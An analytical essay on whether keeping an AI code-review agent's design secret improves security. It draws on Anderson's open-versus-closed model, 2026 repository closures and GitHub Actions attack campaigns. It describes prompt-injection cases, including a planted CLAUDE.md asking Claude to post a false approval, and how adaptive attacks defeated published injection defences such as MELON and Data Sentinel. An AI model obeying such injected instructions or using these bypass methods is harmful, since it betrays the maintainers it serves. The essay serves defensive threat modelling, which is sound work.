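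Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code* that the leak exposed around 500,000 lines of code in roughly 1,900 files. Anthropic confirmed the leak, called it a packaging issue caused by human error, and said that it involved no customer data or credentials. The leak included the harness, with many of the instructions and guardrails that shape how the product behaves, but not the model's weights. Roy Paz, a researcher at the security company LayerX, told Nolan that such details could help sophisticated attackers work around safeguards, but he did not report an attack that had used the code.

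Anthropic had made a similar mistake in February 2025, when an early version of Claude Code also exposed its original code and the company took it down. Two exposures of the same design in about thirteen months are good evidence for Shannon's view that a design doesn't stay secret.

The case also shows why it matters whether a secret can be replaced. If a token had leaked, Anthropic could have cancelled it, making every copy useless. But it can't make people forget the leaked harness, and any new version it publishes will probably share most of the old design. The attacker also gained less than the size of the leak suggests, because users already had the finished program on their machines, and a patient attacker could have studied that with more effort.

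### Secrecy as an extra hurdle

It can still be sensible to keep a design private. Citizendium's *Kerckhoffs' Principle* quotes the security researcher Steven Bellovin, who recalls a former official at the US National Security Agency's computer security centre saying that designers there assumed the first unit of any new device went straight to the Kremlin. Once designers have made that assumption, Bellovin sees nothing wrong with trying to keep the device secret, because secrecy gives the enemy one more obstacle. His example is Enigma, the German cipher machine of the Second World War, which held up British codebreakers partly because they didn't know how the keyboard connected to the rotors.

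The maintainers of the reviewer might reasonably keep some details private, such as how many suspicious pull requests an account can submit before they flag it. A stranger then has to guess the threshold, and guessing too high may get the account blocked. The secret takes little effort to keep, and the maintainers can change the number whenever they like.

The maintainers can check whether they are relying on the threshold staying secret by assuming the attacker knows it and asking whether the claim about the token still holds. If the agent's token can only post comments, a stranger who learns the threshold gets more attempts but still can't rewrite the repository. If the token can write files and the threshold is the only thing limiting a determined attacker, the maintainers are relying on a secret that anyone with a few spare accounts could discover.

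Keeping a whole codebase secret has a bigger drawback, because it also keeps out people who would have found and reported bugs. We can't use Kerckhoffs's principle to decide whether the secrecy is worth that drawback.

### Anderson's model of open and closed systems

In *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* (2002), Ross Anderson, a security engineer at Cambridge University, treated openness as a question about software testing. He argued that under certain conditions openness helps attackers and defenders equally, and he developed the argument further in a later version of the paper.

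His model gives each bug a rate $\varepsilon$, which is how often random testing would trigger it. Testers tend to find the frequent bugs first and remove them. After $t$ hours of testing, a bug with rate $\varepsilon$ is still there with probability $e^{-\varepsilon t}$. If $\rho(\varepsilon)$ describes how many bugs the program has at each rate, the rate at which the program still fails is

$$E(t)=\int \varepsilon\,\rho(\varepsilon)\,e^{-\varepsilon t}\,d\varepsilon \;\approx\; \frac{K}{t}$$

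The appendix to Anderson's *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent* explains the last step. In a large, long-tested program, the number of bugs with failure rate $\varepsilon$ is roughly $K/\varepsilon$, so rare bugs greatly outnumber frequent ones. The two $\varepsilon$ terms cancel, and the integral of $Ke^{-\varepsilon t}$ is $K/t$. The constant $K$ is lower when the code was better to begin with. Doubling the amount of testing only halves the failure rate, which matches the slow improvement that engineers see in practice.

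Now suppose that hiding the source code makes every bug $\lambda$ times harder to find. If the testers had the source and the attackers don't, attackers find flaws at the rate $K/(\lambda t)$, and secrecy has helped. But if the testers didn't have the source either, their $t$ hours achieved only as much as $t/\lambda$ hours with it. The attackers' rate is then

$$\frac{1}{\lambda}\cdot\frac{K}{t/\lambda}=\frac{K}{t}$$

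This is exactly the same rate as for an open system. Hiding the source slowed the attackers down, but it also left them more bugs to find.

Anderson cites an estimate that $\lambda$ is between 3 and 5 for mature software. The table uses $\lambda = 4$, with $K = 1$ and 10,000 hours of testing.

| Who has the source | Average time for an attacker to find a flaw |
|---|---|
| Testers and attackers | 10,000 hours |
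| Neither | 10,000 hours |
| Testers only | 40,000 hours |
| Attackers only | 2,500 hours |

Anderson doesn't work out the last row, but it follows from the same formula. The row describes a closed product whose source code leaked after outsiders had tested it without the code. The owner is worse off than if the code had been open from the start.

Most vendors would like to be in the third row, and their own staff do have the source. Anderson answers that outsiders usually do far more testing than staff. A company might have dozens of paid testers for some months, followed by tens of thousands of people who try the pre-release version without the source.

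His formula shows how much this answer depends on the numbers. If staff test for $a$ hours with the source and outsiders test for $b$ hours, attackers find flaws at the rate $K/(a+b)$ when the code is open and $K/(\lambda a+b)$ when it is closed. With 1,000 staff hours, 100,000 outside hours and $\lambda = 4$, an attacker needs 101,000 hours on average against the open version and 104,000 against the closed one, only about 3% more. If staff and outsiders each contribute 50,000 hours, the figures are 100,000 and 250,000, so closing the code helps a lot.

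In this model, then, a closed system is never worse than an open one for the same amount of effort. An open system is better only if openness attracts more testing or leads to better code. The extra outside testing has to exceed $(\lambda-1)a$ hours, which is 3,000 hours in the first example and 150,000 in the second. A project with a small staff and many interested users could easily gain that much, but a company with a large security team and few outside readers probably wouldn't.

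### What breaks the symmetry

Anderson's result holds only if there are enough bugs for statistics to apply, the bugs are independent and identically distributed, people discover them at random, and developers fix each one as soon as somebody finds it. He expected real systems to violate these conditions, and he spends most of the later paper on how they do.

Delay in fixing bugs is one of them. Anderson cites a study which found that IBM fixed bugs in its mainframe operating systems the eighth time customers reported them. Customers are also slow to install updates, because an update may stop an important system from working. During the delay, a published flaw helps attackers more than defenders. Eric Rescorla argued that disclosing and fixing flaws could even do net harm if the supply of bugs is large enough, because patched software hardly gets safer while unpatched software becomes trivial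 to attack.

Bugs can also be related to one another. For about 20 years, banks protected cash-machine PINs with special processors that had no known attacks, mainly because few people outside the payment industry had looked at them. After researchers published the first attacks in late 2000, others soon found many more, and the technology became largely ineffective.

Openness may also change the quality of the code and the testing. Programmers who expect strangers to read their work may write it more carefully, which lowers $K$. On the other hand, hostile testers are more effective than paid ones, and secrecy doesn't always deter them. In the early 1990s, when the broadcaster Sky-TV encrypted the channel that showed *Star Trek*, students in Germany who could no longer watch it legally worked hard to break the system.

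In one of Anderson's examples, the attacker has the advantage whether or not the source is open. The system has a million bugs, each of which takes a billion hours on average to find. An attacker needs only one bug and will find one in about 1,000 hours. A defender who spends a million hours will find about 1,000 bugs, and there is roughly a 0.1% chance that the attacker's bug is among them.

### Closing repositories because of AI

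The argument became practical in 2026, because AI systems had become good at finding bugs in source code. In April the scheduling company Cal.com closed its code after five years as an open-source project. In *Cal.com is going closed source. Here's why*, Bailey Pumfleet gives security as the only reason. He argues that finding a flaw used to take a skilled person a long time, but anyone can now use an AI system to scan a public codebase systematically. He compares open code to giving attackers the blueprints to a vault. He doesn't report any such attack on Cal.com.

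His main example is a 27-year-old flaw that an AI system found in what he calls the BSD kernel. It's FOSS, a news site about open-source software, replied that Anthropic's model Claude Mythos had found the flaw in OpenBSD, one member of the BSD family, and that developers had since patched it. The example therefore supports both sides, because an AI system can find a flaw that people had missed for decades, and the owners can fix it once they know.

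NHS England, which runs England's health service, followed in May. Digital Health News' *NHSE to move away from open source over AI security concerns* (2026) quotes new guidance to staff that all source code repositories "must be private by default" from 11 May, with public access only in exceptional cases. According to mHealthSpot's *NHS closes hundreds of open source repositories over AI security fears*, the guidance mentioned Mythos and AI models' growing ability to take in and reason about large amounts of code. Accounts of how much code is affected vary from "some" to nearly all of it. OECD's *NHS England Restricts Open-Source Code Access Over AI Vulnerability Fears* (2026) lists the decision as a precaution, with no actual harm reported.

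Terence Eden (2026), a former government technologist, made the fullest reply in *NHS goes to war against open source*. He argues that most of the repositories hold data sets, guidance, research tools and web page designs, which could hardly cause a security incident. He adds that closing them comes too late, because other people have already copied the code and he has helped to back up every repository. He also says that AI tools are just as effective against closed software, because they can analyse finished programs and probe websites.

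In Anderson's terms, Eden is saying that $\lambda$ is close to 1 for an AI attacker, while Pumfleet's argument holds only if it is large. Neither offers a measurement, and $\lambda$ probably differs between products. Somebody who has a finished program on their own computer can have an AI system reverse-engineer it, so hiding the source may add little protection. Somebody attacking an online service such as Cal.com often has no copy of the program on the company's servers and can only send requests and look at the replies, so closing the source seems more likely to slow them down.

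Existing copies matter less as the code changes. An attacker with last year's copy has the source for whatever hasn't changed but not for anything written since, and Anderson expects new code to contain most of the flaws that matter. Pumfleet writes that Cal.com's production code had already diverged a great deal from Cal.diy, the version the company was releasing to the public, with major rewrites of the login and data-handling systems. To the extent that the public code already differed from what Cal.com ran, as It's FOSS says it did, attackers were learning less from it than the announcement suggests, and outside testers were doing less to protect Cal.com's customers.

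Defenders can use the same AI tools, and this may matter more than $\lambda$. The formula gives a rough idea of what happens when a new tool arrives. Suppose people have tested a product for $T$ hours, and the tool lets attackers and testers alike work $s$ times faster. After $u$ hours of testing with the tool, attackers find flaws at the rate

$$\frac{sK}{T+su}$$

With $K = 1$, $T = 10{,}000$ and $s = 100$, an attacker needed 10,000 hours on average to find a flaw before the tool arrived, and needs only 100 immediately afterwards. After 100 hours of testing with the tool, the attacker's average rises to 200 hours. After 10,000 hours of testing it is about 10,100, slightly longer than before the tool arrived. The danger is greatest just after the tool arrives, and an owner who can run many copies of it at once can shorten that period.

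This is the best argument for closing code temporarily. If staff scan the private source while attackers work without it, the owner gains a factor of $\lambda$ during the worst period. A statement that Eden attributes to a senior technical person at NHS England fits this reasoning: it describes a change of approach "until we're on top of that risk". Keeping the code closed after that is harder to justify, because the owner keeps losing outside help after most of the benefit has gone.

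The calculation assumes that attackers' and defenders' tools find bugs at random and that owners fix them at once. Both assumptions are doubtful. If everyone used the same tool, it might find much the same bugs each time, and an owner who ran it first could fix most of what attackers would find. But Pumfleet complains that each AI security product finds different vulnerabilities. An owner would then have to run all of them, because an attacker might need only one that the owner had skipped.

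Fixing a bug can also take longer than finding it. In January 2026, three months before Cal.com closed its code, GCVE's *CVE-2026-23478* (2026) described a flaw that let an attacker gain full access to any user's account by supplying that user's email address. The flaw affected versions from 3.1.6 until 6.0.7, which fixed it. The entry rates the attack as one that could be automated and records no exploitation at that time. Anyone who ran their own copy and hadn't updated was in more danger after publication than before. Rescorla was worried about this delay in updating. Pumfleet doesn't mention this flaw, so there is no reason to think it caused the closure.

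Others considered the same risk and kept their code open. The forum thread *Cal.com Goes Close Source Because "AI Can Easily Exploit Open Source Software"* quotes a post from the makers of the Discourse discussion software, headed "Discourse is not going closed-source". It also quotes an argument that a defender who finds a flaw can patch it so that attackers can never use it again, and that defenders who share their findings can split the cost of the search. This argument holds only if people install the patches, and only while the number of findable bugs is limited.

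The British government's digital service disagreed with NHS England's approach, though without naming it. Willison (2026), in *GDS weighs in on the NHS's decision to retreat from Open Source*, quotes its guidance of 14 May, which recommends keeping code open by default and closing it "sparingly and deliberately", because closing everything adds costs and can reduce both reuse and scrutiny. The guidance still allows a particular repository to be closed, such as one that contains fraud checks, while harmless ones stay open.

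Anderson wanted somebody to study a program that had split into an open and a closed version, to see which became secure faster. Cal.com and Cal.diy are now such a pair, although they differed before the split and probably attract different attackers. The NHS repositories and their public backups could become another if people maintain the backups. A useful comparison would need the number of flaws found in each version, the time taken to fix each flaw, and the amount of testing each version received. A closed project would have to publish those figures itself.

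## What does a public repository tell an attacker?

A stranger can study the pull-request reviewer's public repository before doing anything that the maintainers could notice.

### Reading the reviewer's repository

| Visible part | What the stranger learns | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Workflow trigger | Which event starts the agent, and whether the job then gets secrets | Approval rules outside the repository's files |
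| Token permissions | Whether the token can change code or only comment | The default, if the file sets no permissions |
| Names of secrets | Which outside services the project uses | The values, and what each secret allows |
| Agent's instructions | What the model looks for and how it reports | How the model will react to a particular wording |
| Permitted tools | What a steered agent could do | Limits set elsewhere, such as a network filter |
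| Configuration files | Which files the harness loads, and whose version | Anything the model's provider adds |
| Who may start the agent | Whether an ordinary account is enough | Which accounts the maintainers are watching |
| Dependency versions | Which published flaws might apply | Whether the project uses the flawed part |
| Past runs and comments | How the agent behaved and why earlier attempts failed | Secret values, which GitHub normally masks, and deleted runs |

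The trigger that starts a workflow largely determines what a stranger's pull request can put at risk. GitHub has two triggers with similar names. A job started by `pull_request` gets no repository secrets and only a read-only token when the change comes from a fork, which is a stranger's own copy of the repository. A job started by `pull_request_target` runs with the project's own secrets and permissions. *GitInject* had to switch Google's workflow to `pull_request_target` for its tests so that the workflow could use its secrets on pull requests from forks. This trigger is most dangerous when the same job also fetches and runs the stranger's code, which anyone can check a few lines further down in the workflow file.

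The workflow file often lists the token's permissions. If it doesn't, the job gets a default from the repository's settings, which outsiders can't open. But the log of each run normally starts with the token's permissions, and anyone with an account can read the logs of a public repository.

A workflow file refers to secrets by name, and GitHub fills in the values when the job runs. In FastUUID, a Python project that the security company GitGuardian (2025) investigated, the publishing job uses a secret called `PYPI_API_TOKEN`. A reader can infer that the project publishes to PyPI, the main registry of Python packages, and that a job in this repository can obtain the token for publishing there. The file doesn't show whether the token still works or how many packages it covers.

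A stranger can learn from the agent's instructions what the model treats as a problem and what a favourable review looks like, and from the tool list what they could gain from a successful injection. They still have to test a particular injection on a copy to find out whether it will work.

If the job fetches a stranger's pull request before the agent starts, the stranger's copies of configuration files such as CLAUDE.md replace the maintainers' versions. The harness then loads the stranger's text and gives it to the model as project instructions.

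A workflow can refer to an outside component by a version label, which the component's owner can later attach to different code, or by a hash that identifies one exact version. *Active Exploitation of Weak GitHub Actions Configurations* (Robinson, 2026), an advisory from the Open Source Security Foundation, recommends the hash because nobody can then swap the code. The hash also shows a stranger exactly which code runs, but it is usually still the better choice, because the stranger could often have guessed the version anyway, while swapped code would run inside the job.

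Records of past runs can contain more than the maintainers intended. Sharma (2026), in *hackerbot-claw*, found that one project had turned off its AI reviewer's full output, but GitHub's job summary still contained the model's complete reasoning about an attack. An attacker whose injection failed could have read the summary to learn how the model recognised it. Even secret values are sometimes exposed. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' research team, found tokens in the files that jobs save after a run, which anyone with read access to the repository could download.

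### From one weakness to a list of targets

An attacker can also search many repositories at once. According to *GitInject*, a GitHub code search in September 2026 returned about 30,300 workflow files that refer to the Claude Code Action, Anthropic's component for running Claude in a workflow. Searches for OpenAI's Codex Action and Google's Gemini CLI Action returned about 2,200 and 1,600. These figures count files rather than vulnerable projects. One repository may contain several of the files, and some probably start the agent only for project members. But an attacker who learns of a weak setting can add it to the search and get a much shorter list.

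Reading public workflow files can save an attacker a lot of work, because they can go straight to a vulnerable project. UT Austin's *A free GitHub account was all it took* describes how researchers scanned about 30,000 prominent repositories and found a dangerous workflow pattern, which they named Cordyceps, in more than 300, or about 1%. An attacker who couldn't read the files would have to try about 100 of these projects, on average, to reach one with the flaw, and defenders could notice the failed pull requests.

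A long list of targets makes even an unreliable attack worthwhile. If an injection worked on only one in a thousand of the 30,300 Claude files, it would succeed about 30 times, even though the maintainers of any one project could correctly say that it would probably fail against them.

Some people already appear to be making such lists. Since October 2025, Datadog Security Labs has confirmed more than 50 "ghost" accounts that query GitHub about many organisations. Their owners created them two to five years earlier and left them unused, which makes them look more legitimate than new accounts. The queries do no damage by themselves, and they don't show which organisations the account owners intend to attack.

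### Attackers with an ordinary account

On 20 February 2026 someone created a GitHub account called hackerbot-claw. According to its profile, it was an autonomous security research agent running on Claude Opus 4.5. Between 21 February and 2 March it attacked at least seven public repositories, according to Sharma, whose company, StepSecurity, sells protection for workflows. It checks projects, by the account's description, against an index of 47 patterns of weakness.

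Robinson lists four things the attacker was looking for, all of which a reader can find in a workflow file: privileged triggers, jobs that run code from forks, unchecked text inserted into commands, and missing checks on who may start a job. There is no sign that the attacker held stolen credentials at the start.

| Repository | Method | Evidence that the attacker's code ran |
|---|---|---|
| awesome-go | Code added to a quality-check script | Confirmed, and a token with write permission stolen |
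| Akri | Code added to a version-numbering script | Confirmed |
| Trivy | Code added to a set-up step | Confirmed, and the repository taken over |
| Microsoft's ai-discovery-agent | Command hidden in a branch name | Likely: a near-instant step took 2 minutes 38 seconds |
| Datadog's IaC scanner | Command hidden in a file name | Likely: a pause of about 2.5 minutes |
| RustPython | Command hidden in a branch name | Partial: the command started but failed to decode |
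| ambient-code/platform | Instructions placed in CLAUDE.md | None: the model refused |

Sharma's article gives three totals for the successful attacks: at least four, five, and at least six of the seven. The total depends on how much weight one gives to an unexplained pause. *Hackerbot-Claw* (Cohen, 2026) confirms code execution only in Trivy, awesome-go and Akri. Datadog believes the campaign validated Datadog's existing controls, while Sharma takes the emergency fixes Datadog made within nine hours as a sign that the attack had worked. Both could be right if the code ran but couldn't reach anything valuable.

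The attacker submitted six pull requests to awesome-go in 18 hours. The first four failed because of problems fetching the code, the kind of error a public log would have helped the attacker correct. The last two ran, and the final one sent the attacker a token with permission to change the project's code and merge pull requests.

Trivy, a security scanner that thousands of organisations use, suffered the most damage. The attacker's code obtained a personal access token, a credential that lets a program act as a GitHub user. Nineteen minutes after the job ran, the attacker used the token to push a change directly to the repository. According to Trivy's owner, Aqua Security, the attacker also made the repository private, renamed it and put an empty one in its place. The attacker then deleted every release between versions 0.27.0 and 0.69.1, and published a suspicious file to a marketplace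 for editor extensions. An attacker who starts with an ordinary account may hold a much stronger credential twenty minutes later, so a threat model has to consider the credentials an attacker could obtain as well as the starting ones.

In six of the seven repositories, the attacker exploited ordinary code. The exception was ambient-code/platform, where Claude Sonnet 4.6 reviewed pull requests. The workflow used the privileged trigger, let any GitHub user start the agent, and loaded CLAUDE.md from that user's pull request. The attacker replaced the file with instructions to edit the project's README, commit the change and post a false approval. Claude detected the injection and warned the maintainers. It also refused a second version disguised as review guidelines.

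Two refusals are weak evidence that the model resists such injections. If it followed half of them, and each attempt were independent, it would still refuse two in a row a quarter of the time.

Even if the model had obeyed, it couldn't have done everything the attacker asked. The workflow's token could write to the repository, but the agent's tools only let it view pull requests, list issues and post comments. The agent could have posted the false approval but not committed a change. Someone who had read the tool list carefully would have asked only for the approval, so the attacker had either missed the list or ignored it.

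Radware, a security company, reported another campaign on 29 October 2026, in which attackers targeted public repositories through issues, pull requests and comments. Radware describes command injection, attempts to send data out of automated jobs, and evidence that some commands ran. This suggests the target was ordinary code rather than a model, because command injection exploits programs that run text from outsiders as commands. An attacker usually needs no stolen credentials to post an issue or comment on a public repository.

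### Attackers with stolen tokens

The attackers in a campaign called GhostAction started with far more access, because they had taken over developers' accounts and could already change the repositories. GitGuardian found that in September 2025 they read each project's legitimate workflows to learn the names of its secrets. They then added a workflow, disguised as a security check, that requested those secrets by name and sent the values to their own server. They took 3,325 secrets from 817 repositories belonging to 327 users. A developer who can change a workflow can normally make it use the repository's secrets, so the attackers did this without steering a model or exploiting a bug in GitHub.

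GhostAction returned in August and September 2026. GitHub's approval checks stopped most of the attempts, but attackers still took 26 secrets from 13 repositories, according to GitGuardian figures in ENTER.CO's *Hackers robaron accesos de GitHub y apuntaron a claves de OpenAI*.

A much larger wave followed on 8 and 9 October. The Hacker News' *GhostAction Compromises About 1,900 GitHub Accounts, Targets Over 30,000 Repositories* (2026) reports that the intruders tried to extract 3,174 secrets from public repositories. Nobody has established how many they received. GitHub began blocking the workflow on 9 October, and ENTER.CO reports that the intruders obtained nothing in further waves on 10 and 12 October.

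The intruders seem to have automated their choice of targets. Infosecurity Magazine's *New Supply Chain Attack Compromises Tens of Thousands of GitHub Repos* (2026) notes that they reached even projects that had been inactive for a decade. Socket's *New GhostAction Wave Hits Hundreds of Repos* (2026) describes a version that went beyond the named secrets and searched source code and its history for cloud and AI credentials. A key that a developer saved in a file and later deleted may remain in the history and still work.

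The published names of the secrets probably contributed less to these thefts than the stolen accounts did. A workflow can request all the secrets available to it without naming any, so an intruder who can add a workflow doesn't need the names. Using the same names as the project's own jobs may mainly have made the new file look more ordinary.

The intruders did need to know which repositories a stolen token could change, and no public file shows this. Attackers in a separate campaign that began on 10 November found this out by opening a harmless-looking pull request in each repository. Help Net Security's *Check your GitHub repos* (2026) counts 4,837 compromised accounts and 61,764 repositories. About one in six of these pull requests went to a repository that the account didn't own, because developers often have write access to other people's projects.

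### Defenders read the same files

Researchers use the same searches to find victims. GitGuardian started with one suspicious change to FastUUID, searched its records of GitHub activity for similar ones, and found hundreds. By then, 100 of the 817 affected projects had reversed the change, and GitGuardian posted warnings on 573 of the rest. The Hacker News' *Attackers Weaponize GitHub Actions Runners to Target cPanel and WHM Servers* (2026) reports that in a different campaign, in July 2026, a single identifier appeared in about 6,100 malicious workflow files.

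Public logs help investigators too. Sharma reconstructed most of the hackerbot-claw attacks from them. Another outsider, Thierry Abaléa, checked the targeted workflows, found that several were still vulnerable, and told the maintainers. Attackers have adapted by deleting the evidence. Those in the November campaign reversed their change within a minute and then deleted the run and its logs, often leaving only a missing number in the sequence of runs.

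Malicious files can remain in a repository long after they are found. By 5 October 2026, maintainers had cleaned up only 124 (16%) of the 772 repositories affected by GhostAction's August and September wave. In 92 cases, the intruders had reused a known malicious workflow left in place since 2025, about a year earlier, and pointed it at a new server. Anderson's result that openness helps attackers and defenders equally depends on prompt fixes, which these owners had not made.

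### Would a private repository have helped?

Making a repository private removes both a stranger's knowledge of its files and their ability to submit pull requests or comments. This would have stopped hackerbot-claw in all seven cases, unless the attacker had first obtained an account with access. It would also have shut out every legitimate outside contributor, which most open-source projects can't accept.

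Maintainers could hide the design without closing the project by running the harness on a private server that still accepts public pull requests. The attacker could not have searched workflow files for targets, but a weak project would still have been easy to attack. At Akri, anyone could start the vulnerable job with a short comment, and a stranger might have learned the command from earlier discussions. An attacker can try a command hidden in a branch name with a single pull request. Hiding the design would probably have done more to reduce the number of weak projects the attacker found than the chance of success against each one.

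Making a repository private gives much less protection against an attacker with a stolen token, because the token can open private repositories too. In the 2025 campaign, the intruder who had taken over the FastUUID maintainer's account also changed an estimated ten of that person's private repositories. SC Media's *GitHub tokens used to breach cloud environments* describes intruders who use stolen tokens to read private code and find references to secrets. Wiz's *Code to Cloud Attacks* notes that a stolen token can also be enough to read a private repository's logs.

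In one campaign, private repositories fared worse than public ones. *Gheist* (McCarthy and Ramati, 2026) describes intruders who used tokens from more than 850 accounts to add a workflow that printed a repository's secrets into its log. The workflow encoded the secrets first, because GitHub masks only exact copies. Since 28 July 2026, GitHub has held suspicious workflow runs in public repositories until a collaborator approves them. Every public run the researchers examined was still waiting for approval, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Gheist Attackers Stumble in Attempt to Abuse GitHub Tokens*. Help Net Security's *Private repos still leak secrets to Gheist, a stolen GitHub token campaign* (2026) reports that the hold doesn't cover private repositories, where the workflow ran.

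This difference exists because GitHub chose where to apply the hold, and GitHub could change that. The hold also doesn't fully protect public repositories. Cybernews' *Large-scale attack pushes secret-stealing malware to 65K+ GitHub repos* reports 1,970 confirmed cases, all publicly visible, in which the November campaign's code ran and took credentials. Researchers can't make a similar count for private repositories, so the figures don't show whether public or private repositories were safer overall.

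Closing a repository after such an attack wouldn't remove the intruder. In the November campaign, attackers used what they stole to change the victims' cloud accounts. Help Net Security explains that some of these changes let the attackers back in even after the owners replace every secret, so the owners have to find and undo each change in every affected account.

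## How much does knowledge of the system raise an attacker's success?

Knowing more about a system usually helps an attacker, but few studies measure how much. Most compare attacks that also differ in the number of attempts, the feedback the attacker sees or the designer's skill. In the comparison that comes closest to isolating knowledge, an attacker who knew how a defence worked beat it in 95% of cases, compared with 76% for one who didn't. The effect of other kinds of knowledge has ranged from almost none to larger than this.

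### Paths, success rates and attempts

Suppose a stranger wants to get the pull-request reviewer's repository token. They need a path, a chain of events that leads from the text of a pull request to the token. If the workflow leaves a copy of the token in a settings file, a path may exist, but a stranger who doesn't know about the file may never ask for it. Once they have a path, knowing the maintainers' instructions may make each pull request more likely to work. If they can practise on a copy of the reviewer, they may need fewer pull requests before one succeeds.

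Let $d$ be the probability that the attacker finds a workable path, and $p$ the probability that one attempt along it succeeds. If attempts are independent, the probability of success within $n$ attempts is

$$d\,\bigl[1-(1-p)^n\bigr]$$

An experiment that attacks each target once measures only the product $dp$, where $d$ is the share of targets for which the attacker has a path and $p$ is the chance that the path works on a given attempt. A result of 20% could mean that the attacker has a path for every target and it works one time in five, or that they have a path for only a fifth of the targets and it always works. After ten independent attempts per target, the attacker would have succeeded at least once against about 89% of targets in the first case and still 20% in the second.

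In this formula, a higher $p$ also means that an attacker who has a path needs fewer attempts, $1/p$ on average. Real attackers can need fewer still, because they change their wording after a failure, which raises $p$. Papers tend to call the result an "attack success rate" whether the attacker had one attempt at each target or hundreds.

### Knowing the defence

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defences against prompt injections and jailbreaks. In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and tries to make the model break its own rules. The original evaluations of most of these defences reported attack success rates near zero.

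| Type of defence | Results of the adaptive attacks |
|---|---|
| Extra instructions or markers in the prompt | Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching: over 95%; RPO: 96–98% |
| Training the model on known attacks | Circuit Breakers and StruQ: 100%; MetaSecAlign: 96% |
| A separate model that filters inputs or outputs | Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor: over 90%; PIGuard: 71% |
| A check that the attacker supposedly can't anticipate | Data Sentinel: bypassed in every case; MELON: 95% |

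MetaSecAlign reported a 2% attack success rate on AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants prompt injections in the emails, files and messages an agent reads while it works. Nasr and colleagues raised the rate to 96%.

Knowledge of the system doesn't explain all 94 points. The earlier test used a fixed set of attack strings, while the new one used a language model that wrote an injection, received feedback on the result and revised it. The attacker therefore had more attempts and more feedback as well as more knowledge. In another attack, a model had 32 sessions of five attempts for each case, and the researchers retrained it on the results. They deliberately assumed plenty of computing power because they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken, not how efficiently.

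The attacker also saw each filter's confidence score after every attempt to get past it. A stranger who submits a pull request wouldn't normally see that score, but three of the four filters are models that anyone can download. If the reviewer's public code shows that it uses one of them, the stranger can run that model and see the score.

Against the defences that only add text to the prompt, the attacks that worked were much like those that work on an undefended model. The attacker seems to have needed persistence more than an understanding of the defence.

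The comparison for MELON best isolates the effect of the attacker's knowledge. This defence runs the agent twice, first normally and then with the user's request replaced by a harmless one to summarise the tool results. If both runs make the same tool call, the call probably came from an instruction hidden in those results, so MELON flags it.

An automated search with no information about how MELON works succeeded in 76% of cases, because it happened to find injections that worked only alongside the user's real request. When the researchers gave the search a full description of MELON, it soon found the trick of telling the model to ignore the injection if the task was to summarise. This raised the success rate to 95%, so the defence succeeded in 5% of cases instead of 24%. Both searches made many attempts, so a single injection might succeed considerably less often, with or without the description.

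Data Sentinel relies on an actual secret, a random key. It asks a model to repeat the key while ignoring the text under inspection, and treats the text as safe if the key comes back. As with random markers around untrusted text, the attack succeeded without the secret being discovered. It redefined the user's task in terms mild enough that the model still repeated the key, and the injected text then took over the main task.

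Full knowledge of a defence doesn't guarantee a good attack on it either. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) broke 13 defences for image classifiers and similar models, all of which their designers had already tested with adaptive attacks. The designers knew the defences at least as well as anyone, but they had less practice at breaking defences and perhaps less motivation to break their own.

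### Knowing the model's internals

An attacker who has a model's weights can calculate how each change to the input would affect the output. In *May I have your Attention?*, Pandya, Labunets and colleagues (2025) tested how much this helps against SecAlign and StruQ, two defences that train a model to ignore instructions found in data.

They compared two attacks. GCG, the standard one, adds meaningless tokens (words or pieces of words) around the injected instruction and swaps them one at a time to make the output the attacker wants more likely. The new attack, ASTRA, also uses the model's attention, the weight it gives to each earlier token when it produces the next one. ASTRA first looks for tokens that draw attention towards the injected instruction and away from everything else, then finishes with GCG.

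Both attacks ran for 500 rounds with 512 candidates per round. Each aimed to make the model begin its answer with "Hacked". The table gives success rates against SecAlign on 40 examples, so each example accounts for 2.5 percentage points.

| Added tokens | Llama 3, GCG | Llama 3, ASTRA | Mistral, GCG | Mistral, ASTRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 12.5% | 20% | 32.5% | 75% |
| 25 | 32.5% | 57.5% | 57.5% | 77.5% |
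| 30 | 35% | 60% | 60% | 80% |
| 35 | 45% | 72.5% | 70% | 82.5% |

ASTRA did better in every comparison, by 7.5 to 42.5 points. But both attackers had the weights, so the table shows the benefit of using that knowledge well and doesn't show how much having it helps.

The rows also show that a change in access can easily be mistaken for a change in knowledge. With 35 tokens, GCG succeeded on Llama more than twice as often as ASTRA did with 20. The extra tokens went in front of the injected instruction, so their position may have helped too. Someone writing a pull request has room for thousands of tokens, so maintainers can learn little about how a defence would perform against that attacker from a test with 20.

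A smaller experiment in the same paper comes closer to measuring how much the weights themselves help an attacker. GCG picks promising swaps using gradients, which an attacker can compute only with the weights. Pandya and colleagues replaced this step with random swaps and kept everything else the same. Over 50 examples, the random version got about as close to the desired output as GCG did, so the weights added almost nothing to this particular attack. The random version needed only the probabilities the model assigns to its outputs, which some providers reveal to customers.

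Attackers can also succeed without the weights. Nasr and colleagues beat StruQ in every case they tried, and MetaSecAlign, a later defence of the same kind as SecAlign, in 96% of cases. They used readable text that a language model had refined by trial and error. Many of the successful injections against the trained models posed as system instructions. The tasks and budgets differed from those in the table, so the success rates aren't directly comparable. Still, a threat model shouldn't treat secret weights as protection against prompt injection.

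### Knowing the code

An agent's repository can reveal attack paths that an outsider would be unlikely to guess. Liang and colleagues describe one in an old version of AutoGPT, an open-source agent that could copy a code repository from any web address the model supplied. Before connecting, AutoGPT inserted the owner's GitHub username and API key into the address, so an attacker who got it to fetch a repository from their own server would receive the key.

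The attacker's request to the agent would look ordinary and wouldn't have to mention a key. Someone could find the flaw by chance if they pointed the agent at their own server and inspected what arrived, but a person who reads the function can see it in a minute. A reader can also miss it. OpenAI's Codex, which the researchers used for comparison, opened the right file but moved on to an image-generation module without reporting the flaw.

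*AgentXploit* measures how much of the difficulty lies in finding such paths. The paper tests its system on 72 known vulnerabilities in 12 open-source projects. The system produced a working attack in 88.0% of cases when it was given the flaw and the goal, and in 59.3% when it first had to find the flaw in the repository. The targets, model and automatic success check were the same in both conditions, so the 28.7-point difference comes mostly from knowing where to look.

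In the formula, that is mainly a difference in $d$. The researchers traced the 29 failures in one run and found that the system had never identified the right path in 20 of them, including all five in which the attack would have come through outside content, such as a retrieved document.

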